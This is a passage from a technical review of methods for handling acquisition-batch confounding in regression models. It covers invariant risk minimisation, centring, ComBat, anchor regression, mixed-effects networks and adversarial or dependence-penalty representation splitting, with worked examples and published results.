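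Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a nonlinear model can score almost perfectly on the IRM objective and still rely on context. They construct a predictor that uses context features only where they differ from those in the training environments. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of context features grows, so in practice it would look invariant. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs, and if the correlation between context and target reverses, it can be wrong almost every time. The construction doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but it does make a low penalty on the training batches weak evidence about performance on a new batch.

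Better environments would not solve every problem, because the penalty used in practice does not fully enforce invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a family of problems with two binary features in which two environments are enough to identify the truly invariant predictors. IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, can still choose a different predictor. For squared error, its penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error. The penalty could therefore be zero in every environment even if a model's predictions were too high for some compounds and too low for others.

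### Features whose effect varies

Strict invariance can also remove useful chemistry. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give an example in which

$$y=x_1+k_e\,x_2+\varepsilon,$$

and $k_e$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both features cause the target, but IRM over all the environments keeps only $x_1$. If the modeller knows which environments share the same $k_e$, applying IRM within that group keeps $x_2$ as well and can still discard features that are merely consequences of the target.

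Choraria and colleagues call this partial invariance. One version trains only on environments that resemble the intended test environment, while another trains on all the data but applies the invariance constraint only to the similar environments. Both need outside knowledge of which environments are similar, such as how close together they are in time. The approach also no longer aims to work in every possible environment. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that ERM would probably do better than either IRM or partial invariance if the inputs contained only causes of the target, because there would be no shortcut to guard against.

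### Whether invariance penalties beat ERM

IRM can be applied to regression without changing its objective, and *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) does so to predict a measure of harmful vibration in drilling. Comparisons on real regression data are still scarce. Lin and colleagues and Choraria and colleagues used the same public house-price dataset, with construction periods as environments, but divided and processed it differently. The errors below are on standardised prices, so they are comparable only within each study.

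| Study and method | Training houses built | Average squared error | Worst test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin: ERM | 1900–1950 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| Lin: IRM | 1900–1950 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Lin: environment inference | 1900–1950 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| Lin: ZIN, using year built | 1900–1950 | 0.334 | 0.482 |
| Choraria: ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Choraria: IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Choraria: ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
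| Choraria: partial invariance | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

Compared with ERM, IRM has a slightly lower average error in one study and a higher one in the other, and its error on the worst test group is higher in both. ZIN does much better, which fits the theory because Lin and colleagues standardised prices within each year of construction, so the year alone carried no information about the average price. Partial invariance clearly improves on IRM, but most of its advantage over ERM in average error comes from leaving out the oldest houses. ERM trained on the same recent houses is only 0.004 worse on average, though partial invariance reduces the worst-group error further. These results come from one data set with a handful of test periods, which is not enough to settle the question.

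Much more evidence comes from image classification, and it gives little support to using invariance penalties by default. Creager and colleagues cite a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor its relatives consistently beat ERM after all methods were carefully tuned. More recent work has not reversed that finding. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as performing poorly in new environments, both in theory and in experiments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits to a limited set of training environments. It proposes extending the penalty to artificially varied distributions.

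The strength of an invariance penalty matters a great deal. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the penalty's weight on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on the unseen style was highest at a weight of 0.01. At a weight of 10, a probe could barely identify the style from the representation, but accuracy collapsed because the penalty also removed information about the label. Choosing the weight requires another held-out environment, and many studies have only a few environments.

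Even large comparisons can be inconclusive for this reason. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method that rescales features, not an invariance penalty, in 384 training runs on four image benchmarks. ERM was better on all four, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. A two-sided sign test on four data sets cannot give a p-value below 0.125, however many runs each data set has. Acquisition batches have the same limit, because a thousand more compounds from laboratories A and B make the estimates for those two laboratories more precise but do not increase the number of environments.

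## Subtracting or modelling the effect of a known batch

If a modeller knows which acquisition batch each training example came from, they can estimate what each batch adds to the data and remove it, without searching for invariant features. Two batches are enough. But a difference between batches can come from the measurement or from the things measured, and the modeller can't tell which from the batch label alone.

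### Centring within batches

The simplest correction subtracts each batch's own average from every feature and from the target, then fits the model to what remains. In linear regression, this gives the same feature weights as a regression that also includes one indicator column per batch, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Write the larger regression as

$$y=X\beta+D\alpha+e,$$

where $D$ holds the indicator columns and $\alpha$ the batch effects. Let $M$ stand for subtracting batch averages. It turns $D$ into zero, and it leaves $e$ unchanged because the least-squares errors already average zero in every batch. Therefore

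$$My=MX\beta+e .$$

The errors $e$ are also uncorrelated with the columns of $MX$. This condition defines the least-squares fit to the centred data, so both regressions have the same $\beta$.

A feature that is constant within each batch becomes zero after centring and can't receive any weight. For example, centring removes a mark that one scanner leaves on all its images. A feature that varies within batches keeps only that variation.

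The following numbers are illustrative, not published results. Two batches of equal size have intrinsic signals with means 0 and 2 and a variance of 1 within each batch. The true slope is 1, but the instrument in the second batch reads one unit too high, so $y=c$ in the first batch and $y=c+1$ in the second. The batch means of $y$ are 0 and 3. The covariance of $c$ and $y$ is 1 within batches and 1.5 between them, while the variance of $c$ is 1 within and 1 between, so

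$$\text{pooled slope}=\frac{1+1.5}{1+1}=1.25,\qquad \text{centred slope}=\frac{1}{1}=1 .$$

Centring only the target would give a slope of 0.5, because the signal would still differ between the batches but the target would not.

With the correct slope, the modeller can split the difference of 3 between the batch means into $1\times2=2$ from the signal and 1 from the instrument. This split is right only if the features capture the signal fully and the slope is the same in both batches. If the measured signal contains noise of variance 0.5, the centred slope falls to 0.667, and the same calculation attributes 1.33 to the signal and 1.67 to the instrument. If instead the relation is $y=0.5c$ in the first batch and $y=1.5c$ in the second, the batch means are unchanged and the centred slope is still 1, but the two lines meet at $c=0$ and are two units apart at $c=2$, so no single offset can correct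 for the batch.

Centring also discards everything the model could learn from differences between batches. In the solubility example, the variance of log S is 5 in the pooled data and 1 within each laboratory, so centring leaves a fifth of it. If the target is constant within each batch, every centred target value is zero, and least squares gives a slope of zero to every feature that still varies, however strongly that feature affects the target.

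### ComBat

ComBat adjusts the inputs before anyone trains a model on them. For feature $g$ of example $i$ in batch $e$, it assumes

$$x_{ieg}=\alpha_g+w_i^\top\beta_g+\gamma_{eg}+\delta_{eg}\,\varepsilon_{ieg},$$

where $w_i$ lists known covariates such as age, $\gamma_{eg}$ is the amount by which the batch shifts the feature, and $\delta_{eg}$ is the factor by which it stretches the noise. The correction subtracts the estimated shift, divides the noise by the estimated factor, and leaves the covariates' contribution in place.

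A batch with few examples gives poor estimates of its shifts. ComBat therefore uses empirical Bayes estimation, which draws on all the features together. After standardising the data, it pulls each feature's estimated shift $\hat\gamma_{eg}$ towards the batch's average shift $\bar\gamma_e$:

$$\gamma^*_{eg}=\frac{n_e\tau_e^2\,\hat\gamma_{eg}+\delta_{eg}^2\,\bar\gamma_e}{n_e\tau_e^2+\delta_{eg}^2}.$$

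Here $n_e$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\tau_e^2$ is the variance of the shifts across features. When $n_e=5$, $\tau_e^2=0.1$ and $\delta_{eg}^2=1$, a feature's own estimate gets a weight of one third.

The choice of covariates largely determines whether the correction is sound. Without covariates, ComBat treats every difference between batch means as technical. If the batches differ in age, as in the case Bridgeford and colleagues describe, the correction would remove part of the effect of age. In the solubility example, it would give A's soluble compounds and B's greasy ones the same average descriptors, and a model trained on the corrected data couldn't predict the gap of four log units.

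Adding the target to the covariates protects that gap but introduces a different error. As an illustration, take a descriptor that has no relation to solubility and no batch effect, measured on 50 compounds from each laboratory, with a variance of 1. A least-squares fit that includes a laboratory indicator passes exactly through both laboratory means, so

$$\bar x_B-\bar x_A=\hat\gamma+\hat\beta\,(\bar y_B-\bar y_A).$$

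After the correction subtracts $\hat\gamma$, the laboratories differ by $\hat\beta$ times their difference in solubility. The slope $\hat\beta$ reflects only chance correlation inside the laboratories and is typically about 0.1 in size. With a solubility gap of four log units, it creates a difference of about 0.4 between the laboratories, twice what chance alone would typically produce. About 38% of such useless descriptors would then appear related to solubility in a standard test at the 5% level that ignores the correction.

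That figure is for plain least squares. ComBat's shrinkage would change the figure but not its cause, which is that the correction extends a chance relation within laboratories to the large difference between them. The problem gets worse as confounding increases, and with perfect confounding the batch shift can't be separated from the target's contribution using the data. Correcting with the target is also impossible for new examples, because their target is unknown.

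### Matched controls

A laboratory can avoid this problem by measuring the same reference material in every batch. In the two-batch example, the instrument would read 0 for a reference sample with $c=0$ in the first batch and 1 in the second. The difference gives the instrument's offset without a slope or a complete set of features, even if every other sample in a batch has the same target value. Repeated measurements of one compound in different laboratories, like those that Ramani and colleagues compared, can be used in the same way after the data have been collected.

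In cell biology, the reference is usually a group of untreated cells on the same plate. *PerturbJEPA* (Pang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug's effect as the average gene expression of the treated cells minus that of control cells from the same plate and with the same cell background. The subtraction removes anything the plate adds equally to both groups, but not effects that multiply the readings, since a plate that doubles all readings also doubles the difference. It also adds the controls' sampling noise to that of the treated cells.

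Pang and colleagues found that even when the data include controls, a trained network can keep the large differences between cell backgrounds while losing the smaller ones between treated and control cells. They tested whether a network could identify the drug and dose behind a response from more than 700 candidates. A network trained to match the treated-minus-control difference was correct 18.57% of the time, because both sides of the match could shrink towards zero together. Adding a term that kept the differences varied raised accuracy to 87.47%. The full model reached 91.46%, compared with 75.57% for a linear model of average expression. The test used new combinations of familiar drugs and cell lines, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a new cell line.

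### Anchor regression

Centring ignores differences between batch means, while ordinary least squares gives them the same weight as differences within batches. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned that weight into a parameter. Write $r=y-x^\top b$ for the error of a linear prediction and $\bar r_e$ for its average in batch $e$, with all variables centred on their overall means. For batch indicators, the method minimises

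$$\mathbb E\bigl[(r-\bar r_e)^2\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[\bar r_e^{\,2}\bigr].$$

The general version replaces the batch average with a linear projection on any recorded outside variable, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call an anchor. At $\gamma=0$, the fit uses only the variation within batches, which is the same as centring, or "partialling out" the batch. At $\gamma=1$, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches instrumental-variables regression, which uses only the differences between batches. That regression finds the causal slope if the batch influences the target only through the inputs and there are enough distinct batches; two batches provide one difference, so they can determine only one slope.

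The modeller multiplies the batch-average part of every variable by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. Predictions on new data don't require a batch label.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a hidden variable $H$ that influences both input and target:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y .$$

The batch $A$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the other terms have variance 1. The slope is $b=1+2/(2+\gamma)$, which equals 2 with centring ($\gamma=0$), about 1.67 with least squares ($\gamma=1$), and 1, the causal value, with instrumental variables ($\gamma\to\infty$). The next table gives the mean squared errors derived from these equations when a new batch shifts $X$ by a fixed amount.

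| Method | Slope | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring ($\gamma=0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Instrumental variables ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope has the same error whatever the shift, but an intermediate $\gamma$ gives a lower error for moderate shifts. More generally, in linear models, the anchor objective equals the worst error over all shifts that are in the directions in which the training batches differ and are up to about $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in training.

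Centring does worst here under any substantial shift, although it was the right method in the earlier example with the faulty instrument. There, the anchor solution is

$$b=\frac{1+1.5\,\gamma}{1+\gamma},$$

which rises from the true slope of 1 to 1.5 as $\gamma$ increases. The batch affects the target directly in that example, through the instrument, so the difference between batch means is misleading. In the example with $H$, the variation inside the batches is misleading, because $H$ varies there. A modeller therefore needs to know where the confounding lies before choosing $\gamma$, and training error gives no guidance, since it is always lowest at $\gamma=1$.

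In the faulty-instrument example, the guarantee holds for an unusual kind of new batch, in which the signal and the instrument's error change together in the same proportion as in training. One example is a third laboratory with a mean signal of 4 and an offset of 2. The slope of 1.5 would be wrong for a laboratory with accurate instruments.

### Metadata normalisation inside a network

ComBat and centring adjust a model's input variables, but a neural network can still recover the batch from combinations of inputs that don't appear to reveal it individually. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) therefore moves the correction inside the network. It adds a layer that regresses learned features on recorded variables, such as the site or the patient's age, and passes on only the residuals. If the recorded variables are batch indicators, this amounts to centring the learned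 features within each batch.

The features change at every training step, so the layer has to estimate the regression again each time, and each step uses only a mini-batch of $m$ examples. Lu and colleagues compute the part that depends on the recorded variables $u_i$ once, from all $N$ training examples, and estimate the rest from the mini-batch:

$$\hat\beta=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_iu_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}\;\frac Nm\sum_{i\in\text{mini-batch}}u_i f_i .$$

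At test time the layer uses a running average of these coefficients.

When the recorded variables correlate with the target, Lu and colleagues add the target to the regression and subtract only the part attributed to the recorded variables. This assumes that the batch disturbs the inputs and not the target. In the two-batch example, suppose the network has learned the intrinsic signal exactly, so $f=c$. Without the target in the regression, the layer subtracts 2 from the feature in the second batch, which removes a real difference. With the target included, the regression gives $c=y-1$ in the second batch, so the layer adds 1 to the feature there and reproduces the instrument's error.

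Lu and colleagues tested the layer on 2,000 synthetic images in two classes. The intended signal was the brightness of one pair of spots, and the confounder was the brightness of another spot. The classes overlapped, so a classifier that ignored the confounder could reach at most 83.3% accuracy. An ordinary network reached 94.1% by using the confounder. With the layer throughout the network, accuracy was 89.5% with mini-batches of 200, 82.8% with 1,000 and 83.4% with 2,000, the size of the whole data set. Small mini-batches left much of the confounding in place.

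On real data, the new layer made the features much less dependent on the data source, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. The researchers classified brain scans from one hospital into four diagnostic groups, after adding scans from two other studies with different mixes of diagnoses to the training data. Average accuracy over the four groups was 47.5% with the new layer and 46.1% with the best standard normalisation. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 41.7% for healthy people and from 51.4% to 73.7% for people with mild cognitive impairment. It fell from 66.9% to 32.4% for people with HIV and from 52.4% to 42.0% for those with an HIV-related cognitive disorder.

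*A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) replaces the exact regression with a penalty during training, which allows small mini-batches. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, found the penalty's strength hard to tune and its results variable. Their own version, R-MDN, keeps the regression but updates it one example at a time. It stores the coefficients $\beta$ and a matrix $P$, the inverse of the sum in the formula above. For a new example with recorded variables $u$ (including the target) and feature $f$, the update is

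$$P\leftarrow P-\frac{P\,u\,u^\top P}{1+u^\top P\,u},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta+P\,u\,(f-u^\top\beta).$$

If $u$ contained only batch indicators, $\beta$ would be a running average of the feature in each acquisition batch. The recursion doesn't need large mini-batches, and it can continue when new data arrive. The stored coefficients include features from earlier versions of the network, which Shah and colleagues accept as an approximation. They also add a small constant to the matrix so that its inverse always exists. When batch and target are perfectly confounded, many ways of dividing the feature between them fit the data equally well, and the constant determines which one the regression returns.

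Shah and colleagues tested the methods on synthetic images that arrived in five stages, with both the signal and the confounder changing between stages. They measured how far each method's accuracy was from the best accuracy possible without the confounder. The average distance was 28 percentage points for an ordinary network, 13 for separate metadata normalisation at each stage, 5 for the penalty version and 2 for R-MDN. R-MDN also reduced the distance from 11 points to 6 in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

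The real tasks were again classification, and the confounder was age, sex or stage of puberty, not the acquisition batch. In one, a network predicted children's sex from 10,686 brain scans, and the confounder was puberty, which was further advanced in the girls. R-MDN lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.1%. It reduced the features' dependence on the puberty score, measured by squared distance correlation, from 0.022 to 0.009 in girls and from 0.013 to 0.010 in boys. The original layer, limited to mini-batches of 128, raised the dependence to 0.062 in girls. Regressing the puberty score out of the raw pixels before training left the dependence slightly higher than no correction did, which supports correcting inside the network.

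The position of the layer mattered too. On photographs of skin lesions, one R-MDN layer near the output gave 69% accuracy, close to the uncorrected network's 71%, but layers in every block of the transformer lowered it to between 53% and 55%. Shah and colleagues argue that lower accuracy can be a good sign, because the uncorrected network may be using the confounder. That is possible, but the layer is built to reduce dependence on the confounder, so errors on data with a different link between confounder and target would be stronger evidence. In the skin-lesion task, accuracy on stages the model hadn't yet trained on fell from 51% to 40%.

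### Random effects and shrinkage

Mixed-effects models keep the batch effects in the prediction, but separately from the part that all batches share. The simplest version, with $j$ for the batch, is

$$y=f(x)+b_j+\varepsilon,\qquad b_j\sim N(0,\sigma_b^2),\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma_e^2).$$

The function $f$ is the fixed effect, and $b_j$ is the random effect, a batch-specific intercept that the model treats as a draw from a common distribution. Once $f$ and the variances are known, the best estimate of a batch's intercept is

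$$\hat b_j=\frac{n_j\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_e^2+n_j\sigma_b^2}\times(\text{average of }y-f(x)\text{ in batch }j).$$

This is the same kind of shrinkage as in ComBat. If the two variances are equal, a batch with one example gets half of its observed deviation, and a batch with nine gets 90%.

Simchoni and Rosset (2022), in *Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks*, use a neural network for $f$ in a method they call LMMNN. They train it by minimising

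$$\tfrac12\,(y-f(X))^\top V^{-1}(y-f(X))+\tfrac12\log|V|,\qquad V=\sigma_b^2ZZ^\top+\sigma_e^2I,$$

where $Z$ records which batch each example belongs to. The matrix $V$ is large, so LMMNN inverts only the part that belongs to the current mini-batch. With one intercept per acquisition batch, this is exact if each mini-batch contains one whole acquisition batch, a rare case in which the two meanings of "batch" coincide. With random mini-batches it is an approximation, which worked well in their simulation with 100,000 examples and five batch variables of 1,000 levels each.

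For batches of $n$ examples each, the first term of this loss is, up to a constant factor, the anchor objective with

$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+n\sigma_b^2}.$$

A linear random-intercept model is therefore a compromise between centring and least squares, and it approaches centring as the batches grow. In the two-batch example, the offsets of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25. If noise of variance 1 is added to the target, the slope would be about 1.11 with 10 examples per batch and 1.02 with 100. The slope stays above 1 because the model assumes that batch effects are unrelated to the features, but here the batch with the higher signal also has the higher offset.

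This protection can fail when $f$ is a neural network, even though the formula separates $f$ from $b_j$. If the input reveals the batch, $f$ can learn the batch averages itself, and the loss then favours a batch variance of zero. The solubility model could do this, since molecular structure reveals the laboratory.

Random effects can still improve predictions for known sources. In *The Climber's Grip*, Boeker, Swarbrick and colleagues (2026) gave each of 19 climbers a random effect in networks that relate muscle activity and other body signals to reported fear, and regression errors generally fell. That result concerns personalisation rather than the removal of a shortcut.

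### ARMED

*Adversarially-Regularized Mixed Effects Deep Learning (ARMED) Models Improve Interpretability, Performance, and Generalization* (Nguyen, Treacher and Montillo, 2023) describes a mixed-effects network that uses an adversarial classifier to keep batch information out of its shared part. The shared part is an ordinary network, which computes features $h(x)$ and from them a shared prediction $\hat y_F$. The classifier is trained to identify the batch from the outputs of this network's layers, and training penalises the network when the classifier succeeds.

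A separate component then learns batch-specific slopes $u_j$ on the features and a batch-specific intercept $u_{j0}$. Each of these has a distribution centred on zero, and a penalty limits how far the learned distribution can depart from the prior. For regression with an additive mixing step, the final prediction is

$$\hat y_M=\hat y_F+h(x)^\top u_j+u_{j0}.$$

The training loss combines all the parts:

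$$L(y,\hat y_M)+\lambda_F L(y,\hat y_F)-\lambda_g L_{\text{batch}}+\lambda_K\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\bigr).$$

The second term makes the shared prediction useful on its own. $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the adversary's error, so subtracting it favours features that carry little information about the batch. The last term measures the distance between the learned distribution $q$ of the batch effects and the prior $p$. The published tests of ARMED are classification tasks, where the mixing step adds the batch effects before the output is converted to a probability. *Fairness-enhancing mixed effects deep learning* (Nguyen, Wang and Montillo, 2023) extended the design to regression with squared error.

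The main medical test was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years. The models trained on 20 study sites, with 34 others held out. On the training sites, ARMED had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.884 for an ordinary network. On the held-out sites, it had 0.837, compared with 0.811 for LMMNN, the next best method. The network with the adversary but no batch effects did worst on both sets of sites, with 0.811 and 0.723.

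The learned intercepts in that test had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of people at each site who developed the disease, so they reflected whom each site recruited as well as how it measured them. The intercepts therefore improve predictions while recruitment stays the same but bias them once it changes.

Two further tests used brain scans from different sites and cell images from different days. The next table gives AUROCs for the full model, a version without the adversary, and one that received random batch labels at test time.

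| Task and test data | Full ARMED | No adversary | Random batch labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's diagnosis, known sites | 0.900 | 0.816 | 0.585 |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis, new sites | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.551 |
| Cell images, known days | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.732 |
| Cell images, new days | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.712 |

The adversary made almost no difference to performance on new batches in these two tasks. In the diagnosis task, the researchers had chosen training sites where the make of scanner was associated with the disease, and ARMED did much worse on new sites than on known ones, with or without the adversary. The adversary did clearly affect which features the shared network relied on. The researchers added five artificial features, related to the outcome only through the site, to the dementia data. Three of them ranked among the ten most important features in ARMED without its adversary,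 in LMMNN and in an ordinary network, but none did in the full ARMED model. In *UQ-ARMED*, Treacher, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) later trained 30 such models on random subsets of the data and found that the weights on artificial features of this kind were not statistically significant.

A much simpler method, giving an ordinary network the batch label as an extra input, was competitive with ARMED in simulations. On points from two intertwined spirals, divided into ten batches, it scored 76.4% when the data included confounded features, compared with 74.5% for ARMED. However, it relied more on the confounded features, and that reliance doesn't lower the score on random test data from the same ten batches.

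### Many batches and sampled effects

*Enabling Mixed Effects Neural Networks for Diverse, Clustered Data Using Monte Carlo Methods* (Tschalzev, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) presents MC-GMENN, a method for data with thousands of batches. In each round of training, MC-GMENN samples the batch effects from their distribution given the data, then updates the network while those samples stay fixed. This avoids LMMNN's matrix inversions and ARMED's approximate distributions.

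The researchers compared the three methods on nine simulated classification tasks with between 100 and 10,000 batches. On average, MC-GMENN's AUROC was 0.21% below that of the best method on each task, LMMNN's was 0.33% below and ARMED's was 8.12% below. The average error in the estimated batch variance was 0.21 for MC-GMENN, 0.75 for LMMNN and 0.79 for ARMED. ARMED's prior was set to a very small variance and kept the estimates close to that value. Its adversary also has to distinguish as many classes as there are batches.

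These results are weak evidence about regression with a few confounded laboratories. LMMNN struggles in classification because it has to approximate an integral, which has an exact solution when the target is numerical and the noise is normal. Tschalzev and colleagues describe LMMNN as very well suited to regression. The simulated batch effects also follow a normal distribution, as all three models assume.

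### Predicting for a batch with no known effect

A new laboratory has no estimated intercept, and a metadata-normalisation layer with site indicators has no coefficient for it either. LMMNN sets the unknown effect to zero and predicts $f(x)$. MC-GMENN does the same, and its loss includes a term that trains the network to predict well with all batch effects at zero. If the new batch really comes from the same distribution as the old ones, this choice raises the expected squared error by $\sigma_b^2$. With $n$ measured examples from the new batch, the shrinkage formula reduces the increase to

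$$\frac{\sigma_b^2\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2+n\,\sigma_b^2}.$$

When both variances are 1, nine measurements reduce it from 1 to 0.1. Under different assumptions, one can also correct a new batch using its own statistics, without target values.

ARMED instead uses another classifier to estimate how much each new example resembles each known batch, then applies a weighted mixture of the batches' effects. The published comparison with random batch labels doesn't show that this is better than setting the batch effect to zero, because random labels apply the wrong batch's effects, which can easily do more harm than applying none. ARMED outperforms LMMNN on new dementia sites, which is indirect evidence for the weighted mixture, but the two models also differ in other ways.

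The mixture can also bring back the shortcut that the adversary removed. If a new laboratory shares A's house style but works on insoluble compounds, the classifier will match its molecules to A and add A's intercept, which reflects A's soluble compounds. The combined prediction $\hat y_M$ will then be too high. For such a laboratory, the shared prediction $\hat y_F$ is safer, provided the adversary has removed the house style from it.

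## Splitting the learned representation in two

ARMED describes each batch's contribution with a slope and an intercept. Other methods leave its form open and let a neural network learn it. An encoder $f_\theta$, the part of the network that turns an input into learned features, divides those features into a part $z_1$ for the target and a part $z_2$ for the context. One output layer $h_1$ predicts the target from $z_1$, and another, $h_2$, predicts the recorded batch $e$ from $z_2$. For regression, training would minimise

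$$\mathbb E\bigl[(h_1(z_1)-y)^2\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\ell(h_2(z_2),e)\bigr]+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2),\qquad (z_1,z_2)=f_\theta(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the batch and $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. New predictions use only $z_1$. Without the last term, nothing keeps the context out of $z_1$, because the training error is lower when $z_1$ contains it. The methods differ mainly in this penalty.

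### Adversarial prediction of the batch

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has only one representation, $z$, and removes the context instead of storing it in a second part. Like ARMED, it trains the encoder against a batch classifier, here with parameters $\phi$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,h}\;\max_{\phi}\;\;\mathbb E\bigl[(h(z)-y)^2\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p_\phi(e\mid z)\bigr].$$

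A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the batch classifier allows both to be trained in a single step. The layer leaves $z$ unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. Each update therefore improves the classifier while moving the encoder in the direction that makes the classifier worse.

If the classifier were always the best possible, the second term would equal, up to a constant, $\lambda$ times the mutual information between $z$ and the batch, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In practice the classifier is a network of limited size that trains alongside the encoder, so a high classification error can mean either that $z$ contains no information about the batch or only that this classifier hasn't found that information.

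A worse problem arises when the target values are distributed differently across batches. In the solubility example, someone who knew only a compound's true log S could name its laboratory correctly 97.7% of the time by guessing A for values above −3 and B for values below. A representation that contained only the true log S would therefore incur almost the full penalty.

The cost of complete invariance is easy to calculate in this example. If $z$ has the same distribution in both laboratories, so do the predictions, and their average is the same number $m$ in both. The true averages are −1 and −5, so the mean squared error is at least

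$$\tfrac12\bigl[(m+1)^2+(m+5)^2\bigr]\;\ge\;4,$$

with equality at $m=-3$. A constant guess has an error of 5. Even with perfect knowledge of the chemistry, an invariant model could explain only the variation inside each laboratory, the same fifth of the total that centring keeps.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves the corresponding result for classification: when class proportions differ between two domains, the combined error of any invariant representation has a lower limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates this limit in terms of alignment, showing that it rises as the feature distributions match more closely. The earlier paper also gives a counterexample in which an invariant representation with a small error on the first domain still fails on the second. In regression, an encoder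 could fail this way by aligning A's most soluble compounds with B's least soluble ones, which would match the two distributions but reverse the ranking of B's compounds.

In practice, DANN's representation is far from completely invariant, so it may lose less information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) trained DANN on handwritten digits after removing some digit classes from the second domain only. The resulting representation separated the classes less clearly than when both domains had the same mix of classes. But it kept most of the information, since a classifier retuned with labels from the second domain did almost as well as a network trained entirely on that domain. A modeller without labels from the new batch can't do that retuning.

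These results probably explain why DANN came last in Xu and colleagues' regression tests, where different cameras and countries covered different parts of the target range. One solution is to match representations only among examples with the same target value, since a representation equal to the true target then incurs no penalty. This is harder in regression because few examples share an exact value, and two laboratories whose target ranges don't overlap have no examples to match.

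### Minimising dependence directly

A second group of methods keeps both parts and penalises a direct measure of the dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares three such measures against an adversarial classifier.

Distance correlation starts from a mini-batch of $N$ examples. It tabulates the distance between every pair of examples in $z_1$, does the same in $z_2$, and subtracts the row and column means from both tables, which gives $A$ and $B$. The distance covariance is

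$$\operatorname{dCov}(z_1,z_2)=\sqrt{\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}},$$

and dividing it by $\sqrt{\operatorname{dCov}(z_1,z_1)\operatorname{dCov}(z_2,z_2)}$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited data it is zero only if the parts are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relations. Its weakness is the small sample. If context and target agree in 95% of the examples, a mini-batch of 50 contains only two or three examples that could separate them.

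Mutual information is also zero only under independence, but it is hard to compute for learned features. The estimator MINE trains an extra network $T$ to tell real pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ from pairs whose halves come from different examples:

$$D_{\text{MI}}=\sup_T\;\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[T]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[e^{T}\bigr].$$

For any $T$, the expression is a lower bound on the mutual information. If $T$ is poorly trained, the encoder can therefore reduce the estimate without reducing the dependence, much as DANN's encoder can make a weak classifier fail. To reduce this risk, Müller and Berens update $T$ on many mini-batches for each encoder update, which makes MINE slow.

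Their third measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether two distributions are the same by comparing the average similarity of points within $z_1$ and within $z_2$ with the similarity between the two sets. Used this way, MMD doesn't penalize dependence, because it would be about zero if $z_2$ were an exact copy of $z_1$ and therefore completely dependent on it.

Whatever the measure, independence conflicts with accuracy when the training labels are confounded. Suppose that two yes-or-no labels agree in 95% of the training examples and that each output layer predicts yes half the time. If the parts are independent, the two predictions agree only half the time, so one or both must be wrong for at least 45% of the examples. Rebalancing removes the conflict by repeating examples of the rare label combinations until the labels are unrelated in the training data. A correct representation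 can then have independent parts.

### The comparison in medical imaging

Müller and Berens tested these penalties on three classification tasks, each with one known confounder. In Morpho-MNIST, the model had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the writing was thin or thick. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confounder was the patient's sex. The third task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans (OCT), to which they added an artificial image filter as the confounder. In the main experiment, the label and confounder had matching values in 95% of the training examples.

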